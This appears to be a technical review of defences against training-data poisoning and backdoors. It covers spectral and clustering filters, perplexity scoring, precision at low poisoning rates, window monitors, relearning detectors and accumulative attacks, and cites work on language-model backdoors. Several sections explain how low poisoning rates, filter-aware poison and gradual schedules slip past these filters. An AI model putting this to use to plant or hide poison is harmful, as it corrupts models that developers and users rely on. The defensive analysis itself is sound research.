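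The developer must also assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in a class, because the filter removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in all. If only 250 images are poisoned and the filter removes all of them, it also discards 3,500 of the 50,000 clean images, a false positive rate of 7%.

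Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two clusters and generally treats the smaller one as poison. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) points out that the method therefore assumes only that less than half of the class is poisoned.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, still uses spectral signatures. Each device applies them to its own data to find suspicious samples before the main clean-up starts. If an attacker controls the data on only a few devices, the poisoning rate on those devices will be much higher than in the system as a whole, which should make the poison easier to detect there.

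### Loss and perplexity

For text, a common score is perplexity under a reference language model. If the model gives the tokens of a document the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

Documents full of random tokens, like those Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor, should get very high anomaly scores. The researchers placed these documents directly in the training data, so their results don't show how many would have passed a filter.

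Because perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, it can miss a short anomaly in a long document. Suppose an ordinary token has a negative log-probability of 3 and a very surprising one has 12. A document of 1,000 ordinary tokens has a perplexity of about 20. Replacing ten of them with surprising tokens raises it only to about 22, while replacing 500 raises it to about 1,800. Splitting documents into shorter passages helps, but it creates many more chances for a false alarm, since web pages often contain serial numbers, tables and misspelt names.

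The reference model should be trained on trusted text. A model trained on the suspect data may have learned the poison and assign it a fairly high probability, especially if the attacker repeated it many times. The equivalent score for classifiers, the loss on a sample's label, has the same problem. A mislabeled sample has a high loss early in training, but its loss can become very low once the network has learned the trigger.

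| Filter | What it assumes about the poison | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class centre | Lies far from the centre | A centre that the poison hasn't shifted much |
| Local density | Lies in sparse regions | A number of neighbours larger than any group of poisoned samples |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Lies off the surface that clean data occupy | A suitable number of neighbours |
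| Gaussian model | Is improbable given the clean mean and covariance | Trusted data or a robust estimate |
| Spectral signatures | Creates the main direction of variation | An upper limit on the amount of poison |
| Activation clustering | Forms the smaller of two clusters | Less than half of the class poisoned |
| Perplexity | Is hard to predict | A language model trained on trusted text |

### Why a low rate hides a direction

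Suppose that clean and poisoned features have the same covariance Σ, and that their means differ by a vector Δ. If the poison is a share ε of the class, the covariance of the whole class is

Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Poisoned examples add variance only along the direction that separates them from the clean examples in their class. At low poisoning rates, the added variance is almost proportional to the rate ε. The filter finds that direction only if the added variance makes the total variance along it larger than the natural variance in any other direction.

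For example, suppose the clean features have a variance of 25 in one direction, perhaps because some of the birds are in flight and others are perched, and a variance of 1 in every other direction. Suppose also that the poisoned samples lie 20 units away in one of those other directions. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the variance in the poison's direction is 37, which is more than 25, so the filter finds the poison. At 5% the variance is only 20, so the filter uses the natural direction instead, where the poisoned samples look ordinary, and removes images of birds in flight.

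If a score instead compares each sample with clean data, a typical poisoned sample has a squared distance of 400 in the direction of the poison, measured in units of the clean variance, no matter how many other poisoned samples there are. The last column of the table shows the result when the developer has no clean data and estimates the mean and variance from the poisoned class.

| Poisoned share of the class | Variance in the poison's direction | Squared distance, clean estimates | Squared distance, poisoned estimates |
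|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 400 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 18 |
| 1% | 5 | 400 | 79 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 400 | 285 |

Poisoned samples distort the estimate of what is normal when the poisoning rate is high, which partly hides them, but they barely affect it when the rate is low. If there are enough samples to estimate the covariance, a lower rate therefore improves this second kind of score, even though it makes the search for a direction fail.

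The filter's features have to come from a network, which may not separate poisoned examples from clean ones well. A network trained on suspect data with very little poison may learn the trigger only weakly, which shrinks the distance between clean and poisoned features, and one trained on clean data may not respond to the trigger at all.

Tran and colleagues proved a general condition for their method. If the variance of both groups is at most σ² in every direction, the top direction separates them reliably whenever

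‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

A separation of 7.7σ is enough at a poisoning rate of 10%, but the figure rises to 24σ at 1% and about 1,900σ at 0.00016%, the token share of 250 documents in the largest training set of Souly and colleagues. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can succeed with less separation, as it did at 10% in the example. Still, meeting the condition takes a very large separation at the rates that matter for language models.

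Scoring each class separately helps anomaly filters detect poisoned images. In CIFAR-10, 250 images added to one class are about 0.5% of the training set but almost 5% of that class. Pretraining text has no class labels, so the poison in a web corpus stays diluted by the rest of the data.

Filters that look for repetition have a similar weakness. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for poisoned documents among those a language model retrieves to answer a question. It looks for words that recur across the retrieved documents and strongly influence the answer, so it is less sensitive when an attacker has planted only a few documents. The attack is also weaker in that case, which limits the damage from missed detections.

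### Amplifying a weak signal

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) combines a Gaussian model with the search for a direction. Its filter first estimates the mean and covariance of the clean features by a robust method, so a small share of poison can't shift the estimates far. It then whitens the data, rescaling them so that the clean features have the same variance in every direction. In the example above, this would shrink the natural variance from 25 to 1 and leave the poison's direction with the largest variance.

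The final score, from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), uses a parameter α to move between two simpler scores. When α is zero, the score is the squared distance from the mean, and when α is very large, it is the squared projection on the direction of greatest variance. The distance score adds up the ordinary variation in every direction, which can hide a small shift in one of them. The projection score detects such a shift but misses poison spread over several directions. In one test with 500 poisoned images, filtering by the distance score left three in the training set and filtering by the projection score left 118. In a test of another version of the attack, with 62 poisoned images, the distance score left 22 and the projection score left five. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which left none in the first test and five in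 the second.

The number of samples needed for a robust covariance estimate grows with the square of the number of features. The network produced 4,096 features per image, but each class had only about 5,000 images, so the filter keeps only a limited number of directions. When this number was fixed at 20, the filter removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. When it was chosen separately for each dataset, the filter removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

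The filter requires an assumed poisoning rate but no trusted data. In their tests, Hayase and colleagues set it to remove 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, which a real developer wouldn't know. They report that the results were not sensitive to this choice.

### Measured recall on images

Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures on eight main pairs of attacked image and target class. Filtering left at most seven poisoned images when they started with 500, but as many as 57 when they started with 250. In that worst case, the filter removed 77% of the poisoned images. The same attack also had the lowest success rate before filtering, at 74%, which fits the idea that a weakly learned trigger leaves a weaker trace. Retraining on the filtered data still cut its success rate to 2%, evidently because 57 images were too few to restore the backdoor.

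Hayase and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks with fewer poisoned images, again with about 5,000 images in the target class. The table pools the three attacks. Each filter removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, and the clustering filter had an advantage because it was given the cluster to remove images from.

| Poisoned images per attack | Recall, top direction | Recall, clustering | Recall, robust covariance |
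|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 73% | 62% | 100% |
| 125 | 8% | 16% | 100% |
| 62 | 0% | 6% | 100% |

The older methods' recall fell sharply while the attacks still worked. With 125 poisoned images, attacks succeeded 68% to 84% of the time when no filter was used. In a dirty-label attack that changed one pixel, the backdoor needed more than about 64 poisoned images to work, but the top-direction filter became reliable only somewhere above 256. With a number of images between those thresholds, an attacker could plant a backdoor that this filter would not remove.

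With 125 poisoned images in that attack, the success rate rose from 63% to 83% after filtering, probably mostly because of chance differences between training runs. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of clean images, but the filter removed only about 188 images, which could have raised the poisoned share of the class from 2.4% to at most 2.5%.

Other image studies found that spectral signatures missed most of the poison. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* reports that, at a stated poisoning rate of 0.4%, the filter caught 6%, 33% and 45% of poisoned images on three networks and wrongly flagged 7.3%, 7.2% and 6.3% of clean ones. On the first network, it was slightly less likely to flag a poisoned image than a clean one. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), an image study unrelated to the later language-model paper *Sleeper Agents*, reports an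 average attack success of 37% after spectral filtering.

The filter can also fail because the features of poisoned images are very close to those of the target class, which leaves little to detect at any poisoning rate. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on images like this, applying it only to the poisoned class, which contained 100 poisoned images and about 800 clean ones. The filter flagged 135 images each time, so random choice would have found about 15 of the poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none.

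### What a 1% false positive rate means

Even a filter whose recall doesn't depend on the rate becomes harder to use when poison is rare. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. If π is the poisoning rate as a share of all documents, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Consider a corpus of 10 million documents and a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

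| | 250 poisoned documents | 100,000 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 0.0025% | 1% |
| Poisoned documents flagged | 225 | 90,000 |
| Clean documents flagged | about 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Precision | 0.22% | 48% |
| Poisoned documents left | 25 | 10,000 |

In the first case, a reviewer would read about 444 clean documents for every poisoned one. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.002%, or one clean document in 44,000. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* warns of the same effect and recommends treating alerts as a list of candidates for a second, more careful check. That check isn't always possible in federated learning, where, as Pang and colleagues note, the server receives updates that a human reader can't interpret.

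A developer who deletes every flagged document without review may be willing to lose 1% of the clean corpus, but the loss is unlikely to be evenly spread. Documents in unusual dialects or on obscure technical subjects are also anomalies, and a model may need them.

### The poison that remains

The filter's precision is much better with 100,000 poisoned documents than with 250, but the outcome is worse. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few for a gibberish backdoor and 250 were enough. The 25 documents the filter misses out of 250 should therefore be harmless, but the 10,000 it misses out of 100,000 are 40 times the number that worked. To leave fewer than 100, the filter would need a recall of more than 60% against 250 documents and more than 99.9% against 100,000.

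If a filter has recall *R*, an attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents to survive it must plant *n*/(1 − *R*). For 250 survivors, that is 2,500 documents at 90% recall and 25,000 at 99%. The tenfold increase at 90% recall could deter someone who has to write or place each document by hand, but probably not someone who can generate them automatically.

This arithmetic assumes that the filter catches each document roughly independently. Poisoned documents from one attacker usually resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An average recall of 90% over ten attacks could mean that the filter caught every poisoned document in nine attacks and none in the tenth.

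Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that an imperfect filter could still help against a complex behaviour, although they argue that small attack budgets force filters to have "near-perfect recall". In a 4-billion-parameter model, they lowered the poisoning rate from 0.1% of tokens to 0.0005%, or from about 500,000 documents to 2,500. A filter with 99.5% recall would have had the same effect. After all the clean training, attack success within 32 attempts fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, which makes the attack much less useful. The smallest effects are uncertain, because the results came from single runs and an intermediate poisoning rate of 0.01% gave a lower success rate of 0.8%.

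### Tests on language-model data

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarise code. The backdoor made a model give the same false summary whenever the code contained a trigger. Without a filter, three kinds of trigger each reached 100% success, even when only 1% of the training samples were poisoned.

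Each attack was tested against 28 versions of the filter, which differed in the number of directions used for scoring, the model that supplied the features, and whether the filter removed 10% or 15% of the data. The table shows the average attack success after filtering and retraining.

| Poisoning rate (share of training samples) | One to three directions | Ten to 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
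| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The covariance argument predicts the large difference at 1%. When the poison is rare, its direction no longer has the largest variance but may still be among the top 50. At 5% and 10%, the differences are within the margin of error.

The filter did best at the lowest poisoning rate, probably because it removed a fixed share of the data. That share was at least ten times the amount of poison at a 1% rate, but no more than 1.5 times at 10%. The filter therefore also removed clean data at the low rate. When 1% of the samples are poisoned, removing 10% of them means a false positive rate of at least 9%.

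The best settings sometimes did far better than the usual ones. In one attack with a poisoning rate of 5%, they lowered the attack's success rate after filtering from 100% to 4%. But Le and colleagues found these settings by measuring attack success, which a developer can't do without knowing the trigger.

They also tested a newer code model, Qwen2.5-Coder, at a poisoning rate of 1%. For one trigger, about 99.957% of the samples left after filtering were clean, which implies that the filter removed about 96% of the poisoned samples. The backdoor still succeeded in 100% of tests with ten directions and in 50% with 50 directions. Success rates of 12.5%, 25% and 50% in this part of the study suggest that each came from only a handful of test inputs, so the exact values are unreliable. The results do show that a backdoor can still work after a filter removes nearly all the poison.

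Recall predicted the outcome poorly at higher poisoning rates. Its rank correlation with the filter's success in stopping the attack was 0.86 at a poisoning rate of 1% but close to zero at 5% and 10%. Le and colleagues recommend using the share of the remaining samples that are clean, which had correlations of 0.87, 0.57 and 0.57 at the same rates. This measure is sensible because the model trains on the remaining samples. However, the size of the gap between the two measures' correlations is hard to explain, because once the poisoning rate and the amount removed are fixed, either measure determines the other. Le and colleagues also use "false positive rate" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of flagged samples that are clean, or one minus the precision.

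Graf and colleagues measured how much poison gets through the filters developers ordinarily use to prepare web text. These filters check properties such as length, repetition, language and general quality, and were not designed to detect poison. They simulated poisoned comments on real web pages and ran the pages through filters from Dolma 3, an open training corpus. About 28.8% of the pages passed the basic rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three stages.

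The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their natural comments. They were rejecting comment pages in general and could hardly tell poisoned ones from clean ones. An attacker can make up for such losses by posting more comments. Allowing for pages that don't accept comments and for text lost in extraction, Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempted comment has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, 250 surviving pages would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible for automated commenting.

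Some developers have a language model rewrite web text to improve its quality. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions without having to detect the poison, but it preserved about two thirds of the false claims. This is probably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, and a false claim can be well written.

### Attacks designed around a filter

Most of the recall figures above come from attacks that were not designed around the filter being tested. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that attacks designed with a filter in mind can defeat it. In general, an attacker who knows how a filter scores samples can craft poison that stays within both the filter's threshold and the attack budget. A recall of 95% against older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter would catch poison from an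 attacker who has studied it.

The filter may still help if making poisoned samples look normal weakens them, because the attacker may then need more of them. But in experiments by Hu and colleagues, poison written as ordinary prose was more effective than poison in a conspicuous format, and it also gave an anomaly filter less to detect.

A filter fitted to trusted data is harder to defeat, because the attacker can't shift its estimate of what is normal. Hayase and colleagues list several outlier defences that require clean validation data for this reason. The trusted set has to represent the whole corpus, or the filter will flag any subject or style that the set lacks. It is also hard to be sure that a large set of web text is clean.

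An ensemble combines several filters. In the corpus with 250 poisoned documents, suppose two filters each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Removing every document that either filter flags would leave only two or three poisoned documents but also remove about 199,000 clean ones. A developer who wants to review the flagged documents can instead take only those that both filters flag, which gives 202 or 203 poisoned documents and about 1,000 clean ones, a precision of 17%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since one well-disguised document may pass both filters for the same reason. Ensembles of models, such as the monthly classifiers of Wang and Feizi, do not need to identify poisoned samples because they limit how many votes those samples can change.

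Provenance, or information about where each sample came from, can raise precision by narrowing the search. If the developer knows that all 250 poisoned documents are among 100,000 anonymous comments, the same filter flags 225 poisoned documents and about 1,000 clean ones, and precision rises from 0.22% to 18%. Developers can also give more weight to trusted sources and less to anonymous text, as Hu and colleagues suggest, though even a trusted site can publish text written by an attacker.

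Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions during use, because nobody can guarantee clean training data. A backdoored agent eventually has to run the attacker's command, and a developer can restrict the agent's permissions or require a person to approve risky commands. These controls protect against harmful actions but would not stop a model from repeating a false claim learned from poisoned text.

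## How filters respond to constant and changing schedules

Whether the order of samples affects a filter's scores depends on what the filter compares them with. A fixed filter compares each sample with a reference that never changes, such as a language model trained on trusted text, so a poisoned sample gets the same score regardless of when it arrives or how many similar samples arrive with it. If the filter catches 90% of 10,000 poisoned samples, about 1,000 get through under any schedule, and the poisoning rate stays at roughly a tenth of the attacker's original rate throughout.

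A window monitor counts how many samples a fixed filter flags in each stretch of data and raises an alarm when the count is unusually high. It responds to the instantaneous poisoning rate, so it can detect a burst even when no single flag is convincing evidence of poisoning.

A relearning filter updates its reference from the samples it accepts. Its score for a new sample therefore depends on all the earlier data, and an attacker may be able to change the filter. Developers accept this risk where clean data changes over time, because a fixed filter would flag more and more clean samples.

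For some filters, the effect of the poisoning schedule depends on how the developer runs them. The order of the samples does not affect spectral signatures when the developer runs them once over a complete dataset, because the main direction of variation depends only on which samples are in the set. If the developer runs them separately on each month's data, the results depend on each month's poisoning rate, and a burst is easier to find than the same amount of poison spread over years.

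### Counting flags in windows

Suppose a fixed filter has a false positive rate *F* of 1% and a recall *R* of 90%, and a monitor counts its flags in windows of *W* = 10,000 samples. A clean window produces about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10.

At an instantaneous rate *r*, the poison adds an average of

W r (R − F)

flags per window. The false positive rate appears in the formula because each poisoned sample takes the place of a clean one that the filter might have flagged anyway.

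Suppose an attacker places 10,000 poisoned samples in a run of 10 million samples, divided into 1,000 windows. The table compares a uniform schedule, a ramp and a burst that lasts 20 windows. It assumes that the monitor raises an alarm when the extra flags exceed five standard deviations, either in one window or in the running total since the start. The last two columns show when this happens on average. Times in the last row are counted from the start of the burst.

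| Schedule | Highest instantaneous rate | Extra flags per window at that rate | Windows until the alarm | Poisoned samples by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 9 | 32 | 320 |
| Ramp | 0.2% | 18 | 315 | about 990 |
| Burst | 5% | 445 | 1 | 500 |

The burst is obvious at once, but the other two schedules would usually never set off the single-window alarm, because 9 or 18 extra flags are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Over many windows, though, the extra flags add up faster than the random variation. After 1,000 windows, the uniform schedule has produced about 8,900 extra flags, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 315.

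An alarm can still come too late, because the uniform schedule sets it off after about 320 poisoned samples, and 250 were enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. The monitor detects the burst after the fewest windows, but 500 poisoned samples have arrived by the end of the first window. A developer who trains on data as it arrives would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but one who collects all the data first can remove the suspicious stretch before training.

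No single window length suits every schedule. If 100 poisoned samples arrive within one window of 10,000, they add 89 flags, or nine standard deviations. In a window of a million samples, the same 89 flags are less than one standard deviation. A constant rate of 0.1% is easier to detect in the longer window, where it adds 8.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.9 in a window of 10,000. A developer can use both lengths at once, but this causes some extra false alarms.

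The monitor also has to count samples in the order in which they were collected, because shuffling would remove the burst from the counts.

### When the normal number of flags is unknown

The developer can detect the uniform schedule in this calculation only because they know that clean data produces an average of 100 flags per window. A constant poisoning rate of 0.1% raises that average to 109, but so would a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.09%. A few more tables or serial numbers than usual in web data could cause a change that small.

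A baseline measured on trusted data helps if that data is similar enough to the data being filtered. An estimate from 100 clean windows would be uncertain by about one flag per window, or 1,000 flags over the run. Even with that uncertainty, the 8,900 extra flags would be 8.5 standard deviations above the expected total.

Without trusted data, the developer can only compare one part of the stream with another. This works badly against a uniform schedule, which produces about 109 flags per window throughout the run. It works much better against a ramp, because three quarters of the poison arrives in the second half of the run. That half therefore has about 4,450 more flags than the first, a difference of 14 standard deviations. With a known baseline, the monitor detects the uniform schedule earlier than the ramp, but without one it can detect only the ramp. Even then, the developer can't tell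 from the count alone whether the poisoning rate rose or the clean data changed.

With the filter assumed here, the uniform 1% rate in the protein study by Koilakos and colleagues would add 89 flags to every window, while their ramp would add at most 18. A real filter for protein data might do worse, because natural proteins are so diverse that, as Koilakos and colleagues point out, an unusual feature is not enough to show that someone has manipulated a record. If the false positive rate were 10% instead of 1%, the standard deviation would be 30 flags per window, and the ramp would add only 16 even at its end.

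### How far poison can move a relearning filter

The simplest relearning filter stores the average of the samples it has accepted and accepts any new sample within a fixed radius of that centre. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker can shift the centre. They studied attacks on web servers, where the attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that initially lies outside the radius, but the same mathematics applies to a filter for training data. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector's exact state at every moment, so their results are a worst case.

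Since the detector learns only from accepted samples, each new one lies within one radius of the centre. If the average covers *n* samples, one poisoned sample can therefore move it by at most 1/*n* of a radius. A detector with a fixed memory of *n* samples gives every new sample the same weight, so after *i* poisoned samples the largest possible shift, in radii, is

i/n.

A detector that remembers everything gives each new sample less weight than the last, and the shift is at most

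ln(1 + i/n).

With *n* = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 poisoned samples if the memory is fixed and at least 19,000 if it is unlimited. The difference is slight for small shifts. A shift of 0.18 radii takes 180 poisoned samples with fixed memory and about 197 with unlimited memory. Unlimited memory also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the data, although relearning is meant to help it adapt.

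Choosing more carefully which old sample to discard doesn't solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov tried replacing the stored sample most similar to the new one, which should keep the stored samples diverse. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned samples. When each sample had many features, it moved even faster than under simple averaging.

### Clean data pulls the centre back

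Those results assume that every new sample comes from the attacker. If poison is only a share ν of the incoming data, clean samples keep pulling the centre back towards its original position. After *i* samples of both kinds, the average shift in radii under the strongest attack is

(ν / (1 − ν)) × (1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i).

The second factor rises from 0 to 1, so the shift approaches ν/(1 − ν) and never exceeds it. At that limit, the outward push of the poison, which is proportional to ν, equals the pull of the clean data, which is proportional to (1 − ν) times the distance the centre has moved. The limit is 0.1% of a radius at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and 5.3% at a rate of 5%. An attacker who keeps to a constant low rate therefore gains almost nothing by continuing for longer.

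Kloft and Laskov used recorded web traffic to calculate the share of traffic an attacker would need for 20 kinds of web-server exploit. The exploits lay outside the boundary by 5.8% to 17.9% of its radius, so the attacker would have needed 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. It failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. On a busy website, even 5% of the traffic could be expensive to produce.

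The formula also shows how such a filter would respond to the three schedules in the window example. The uniform schedule could move the centre by at most 0.1% of a radius and the ramp by at most 0.2%. The burst's effect depends on the length of the filter's memory. With a memory of 10,000 samples, a burst of 200,000 samples at a 5% poisoning rate is long enough for the shift to reach its limit of 5.3%, just short of what the easiest exploit required. With a memory of a million samples, the shift reaches only 0.9% by the end of the burst. A long memory therefore protects against bursts, but the damage from the other two schedules is limited by their low poisoning rate.

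These limits assume that the average of the clean samples stays constant. If the clean data also drifts in the attacker's direction, it no longer pulls the centre back to where it started.

### Stopping the updates when false positives rise

As the centre moves, some clean samples on the far side fall outside the radius. The filter rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back towards its original position. An attack that moves the centre far enough can therefore speed up.

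Kloft and Laskov propose watching the false positive rate for this reason. If it rises above a threshold α, the detector returns to a saved safe state and temporarily stops learning. The average shift then can't exceed

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

When 5% of the samples are poisoned and the threshold is 0.5%, the limit is 5.8% of a radius, slightly above the 5.3% limit for a filter that never rejects a clean sample.

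They set the threshold at 0.5% for their web traffic because the normal false positive rate was about 0.1% and attacks that made up a small share of the traffic seldom pushed it above the threshold. But they estimated the rate on only 500 held-out requests, so two flagged requests fall below the threshold and three exceed it. A real system would need far more requests. They suggest storing incoming data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a confident estimate, and only then letting the detector learn from it.

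Someone also has to know that the rejected samples are clean. An administrator can investigate a few alarms on a web server, but nobody can check every rejection by a filter that removes 1% of a web corpus, so the developer would need to test the filter regularly on a trusted sample. Freezing the filter also carries a risk, because an attacker who can cause false alarms might use them to keep the filter from adapting, although Kloft and Laskov don't analyse such attacks.

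### Gradual poisoning of autoencoders

A neural network can learn a more complicated model of normal data than a centre and a radius. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. If it was trained on normal data, a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether gradual poisoning could fool autoencoders that monitor industrial equipment. The attacker controls a sensor, such as a water-level gauge, and wants the detector to accept a false reading. The detector regularly retrains on new data that didn't raise an alarm, so the attacker has to change the readings in small steps. As in the centroid study, the attacker knows everything about the detector.

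The poisoning often failed. On artificial signals that ranged from −1 to 1, a detector that processed 100 readings at once could learn to accept a false change of up to 0.4. A change of 0.4 required more poisoned samples than the original training set contained. Any larger change raised an alarm, either on the poison or on clean data.

Kravchik and Shabtai then tried to hide ten attacks recorded at a small water-treatment plant built for research. They succeeded with four, but only after making the false readings less extreme. One of the four was so mild that it needed no poison. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the last. Extra sensors help because their readings are physically linked. A false water level has to agree with the measured flow into the tank, and an attacker who controls only the level gauge can't change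 the flow reading.

A year later, the two researchers and a new co-author got much better results for the attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) simulated seven attacks on data from the same plant. The simpler of their two methods hid all seven attacks with 1 to 11 poisoned samples when the detector processed two readings at a time, and six of the seven with 5 to 39 samples when it processed 30. These samples are long stretches of sensor readings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with counts of images or documents. In the paper's tests on artificial signals, ten such samples were as long as the whole training set.

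It isn't clear why the results changed so much. The 2020 study used false readings recorded during real attacks on the plant, while the 2021 study used false readings made by altering clean recordings. The retraining procedures also differed. In both studies, lower alarm thresholds and more context either increased the amount of poison needed or stopped the attack. A lower threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps, because the detector never learns from data that raises an alarm. According to Kravchik and colleagues, the threshold could have been as low as 0.05, a quarter of its usual value, without causing any false positives on the plant data.

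Kravchik and colleagues also found that, with unlimited time, poisoning could make the detector accept almost any attack on the artificial signals. This is consistent with the firm limit for the centroid detector, which applies to an attacker who supplies a fixed share of the data. In the autoencoder experiments, the attacker could keep adding poison until it outweighed the original data. However, normal changes in the plant can undo the effect of slow poisoning, and an operator has more time to notice it.

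### Accumulative poison and density filters

In the accumulative attack of Pang and colleagues, the attacker makes a model fragile over many updates, then damages it with one batch. The attacker changes the model rather than the filter's reference data, and spreads the preparation over so many samples that none has to look very unusual.

Pang and colleagues scored the poisoned images with four filters. One measured the density of stored clean examples around each image, and another measured the local intrinsic dimension. A third used a Gaussian mixture, which describes clean data as several overlapping clouds, and the fourth used Gaussian discriminant analysis, which fits one cloud to each class. When the attacks had equal limits on how much each pixel could change, all four filters generally scored the accumulative images as more normal than those from an attack without preparation.

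This makes sense, because images that protect the model's accuracy affect it much as clean ones do. But the comparison includes only the scores, not recall at a fixed false positive rate, so it doesn't show whether a developer could have caught enough of the images to stop the attack.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, looked for signs of the attack in the model instead of the images. An accumulative attacker designs each poisoned image for the model's current state, so an older copy of the model should produce a different output for that image. For a clean image, the two outputs should be closer. The score is therefore the difference between the current and older models' outputs for the same image.

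The table shows the average score for clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images, by the number of passes over the data between the two copies.

| Network | Clean, 4 passes | Poisoned, 4 passes | Clean, 28 passes | Poisoned, 28 passes | Clean, 36 passes | Poisoned, 36 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 2.46 | 4.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.98 | 3.65 | 5.70 | 14.54 |
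| Small network | 0.43 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 3.74 | 1.89 | 5.80 |

An older copy of the network usually separates poisoned images from clean ones better, but the best interval depends on the network. For ResNet, the average score of poisoned images is more than five times that of clean images after 28 passes, but less than twice as high after 36. For VGG-11 with a gap of four passes, poisoned images have a lower average score than clean ones. Clean scores also rise as the gap between copies grows, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more clean images. Zhu and colleagues therefore raise the threshold slightly with every batch, at a rate they estimate from trusted data.

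The defence keeps suspicious images but makes small changes to each one that help the model predict its label, stopping when the score falls below the threshold. The table compares this with no defence, with gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) and with a form of adversarial training that corrects every image, suspicious or not. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.3% before the attack. The last column comes from separate runs on clean data.

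| Defence | Accuracy after preparation | Accuracy after the last batch | Drop from the last batch, in points | Accuracy after clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 25.3 | 84.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% | 4.6 | 86.2% |
| Correcting every image | 80.1% | 75.3% | 4.7 | 77.2% |
| Correcting suspicious images | 81.2% | 77.3% | 3.8 | 84.7% |

Correcting only suspicious images gave the best accuracy under attack. Its clearest advantage over correcting every image is that it does much less harm when there is no attack. Its advantage over gradient clipping is smaller, since clipping allowed a drop only 0.8 points larger, did better on clean data and doesn't need to identify poison. On two other image datasets, the last batch lowered accuracy by 1.1 and 3.2 points with selective correction, about the same as with correction of every image. Even the best defence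 left the model nine points below its starting accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The preparation in these tests was also very short. Zhu and colleagues released the last batch as soon as the training loss passed a monitored level. On CIFAR-10 this took at most three batches of 100 images, compared with 1,000 updates in the best-known run of Pang and colleagues. The defence worked against this fast attack, but the tests provide little evidence that it would stop a slower one.

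An attacker who knows about the score can try to keep it low, but Zhu and colleagues found that this weakened the attack on an undefended model. As they tightened the limit on the score, the drop from the last batch shrank from 30.0 points to 5.4. The score therefore appears to measure something the attack needs, which makes it harder to get around than a score for how unusual an image looks.

The method needs an old copy of the model that is free of poison. The experiments had one because the model first made 40 passes over clean data. Under a uniform schedule that begins on the first day of training, every saved copy would have trained on some poison, and the two copies might agree about the poisoned images too.

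### Changing only the schedule

These experiments used different filters, data and attackers, so comparing them can't show how much of a result is due to the schedule. Kloft and Laskov kept the attacker's share constant within each simulated run, the autoencoder studies increased the false readings step by step, and Zhu and colleagues used a few prepared batches followed by a damaging one.

Isolating the effect of the schedule would take little computation for a fixed filter or a window monitor. A researcher could score a set of clean and poisoned samples once, rearrange the recorded flags into a uniform schedule, a ramp and a burst, and count the flags in each window. A relearning filter would need a separate run for each schedule, because the order of the samples changes their scores. Repeating those runs with a short and a long memory would show whether the trade-off that Kloft and Laskov's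 formula implies for a simple centre also holds for neural networks.
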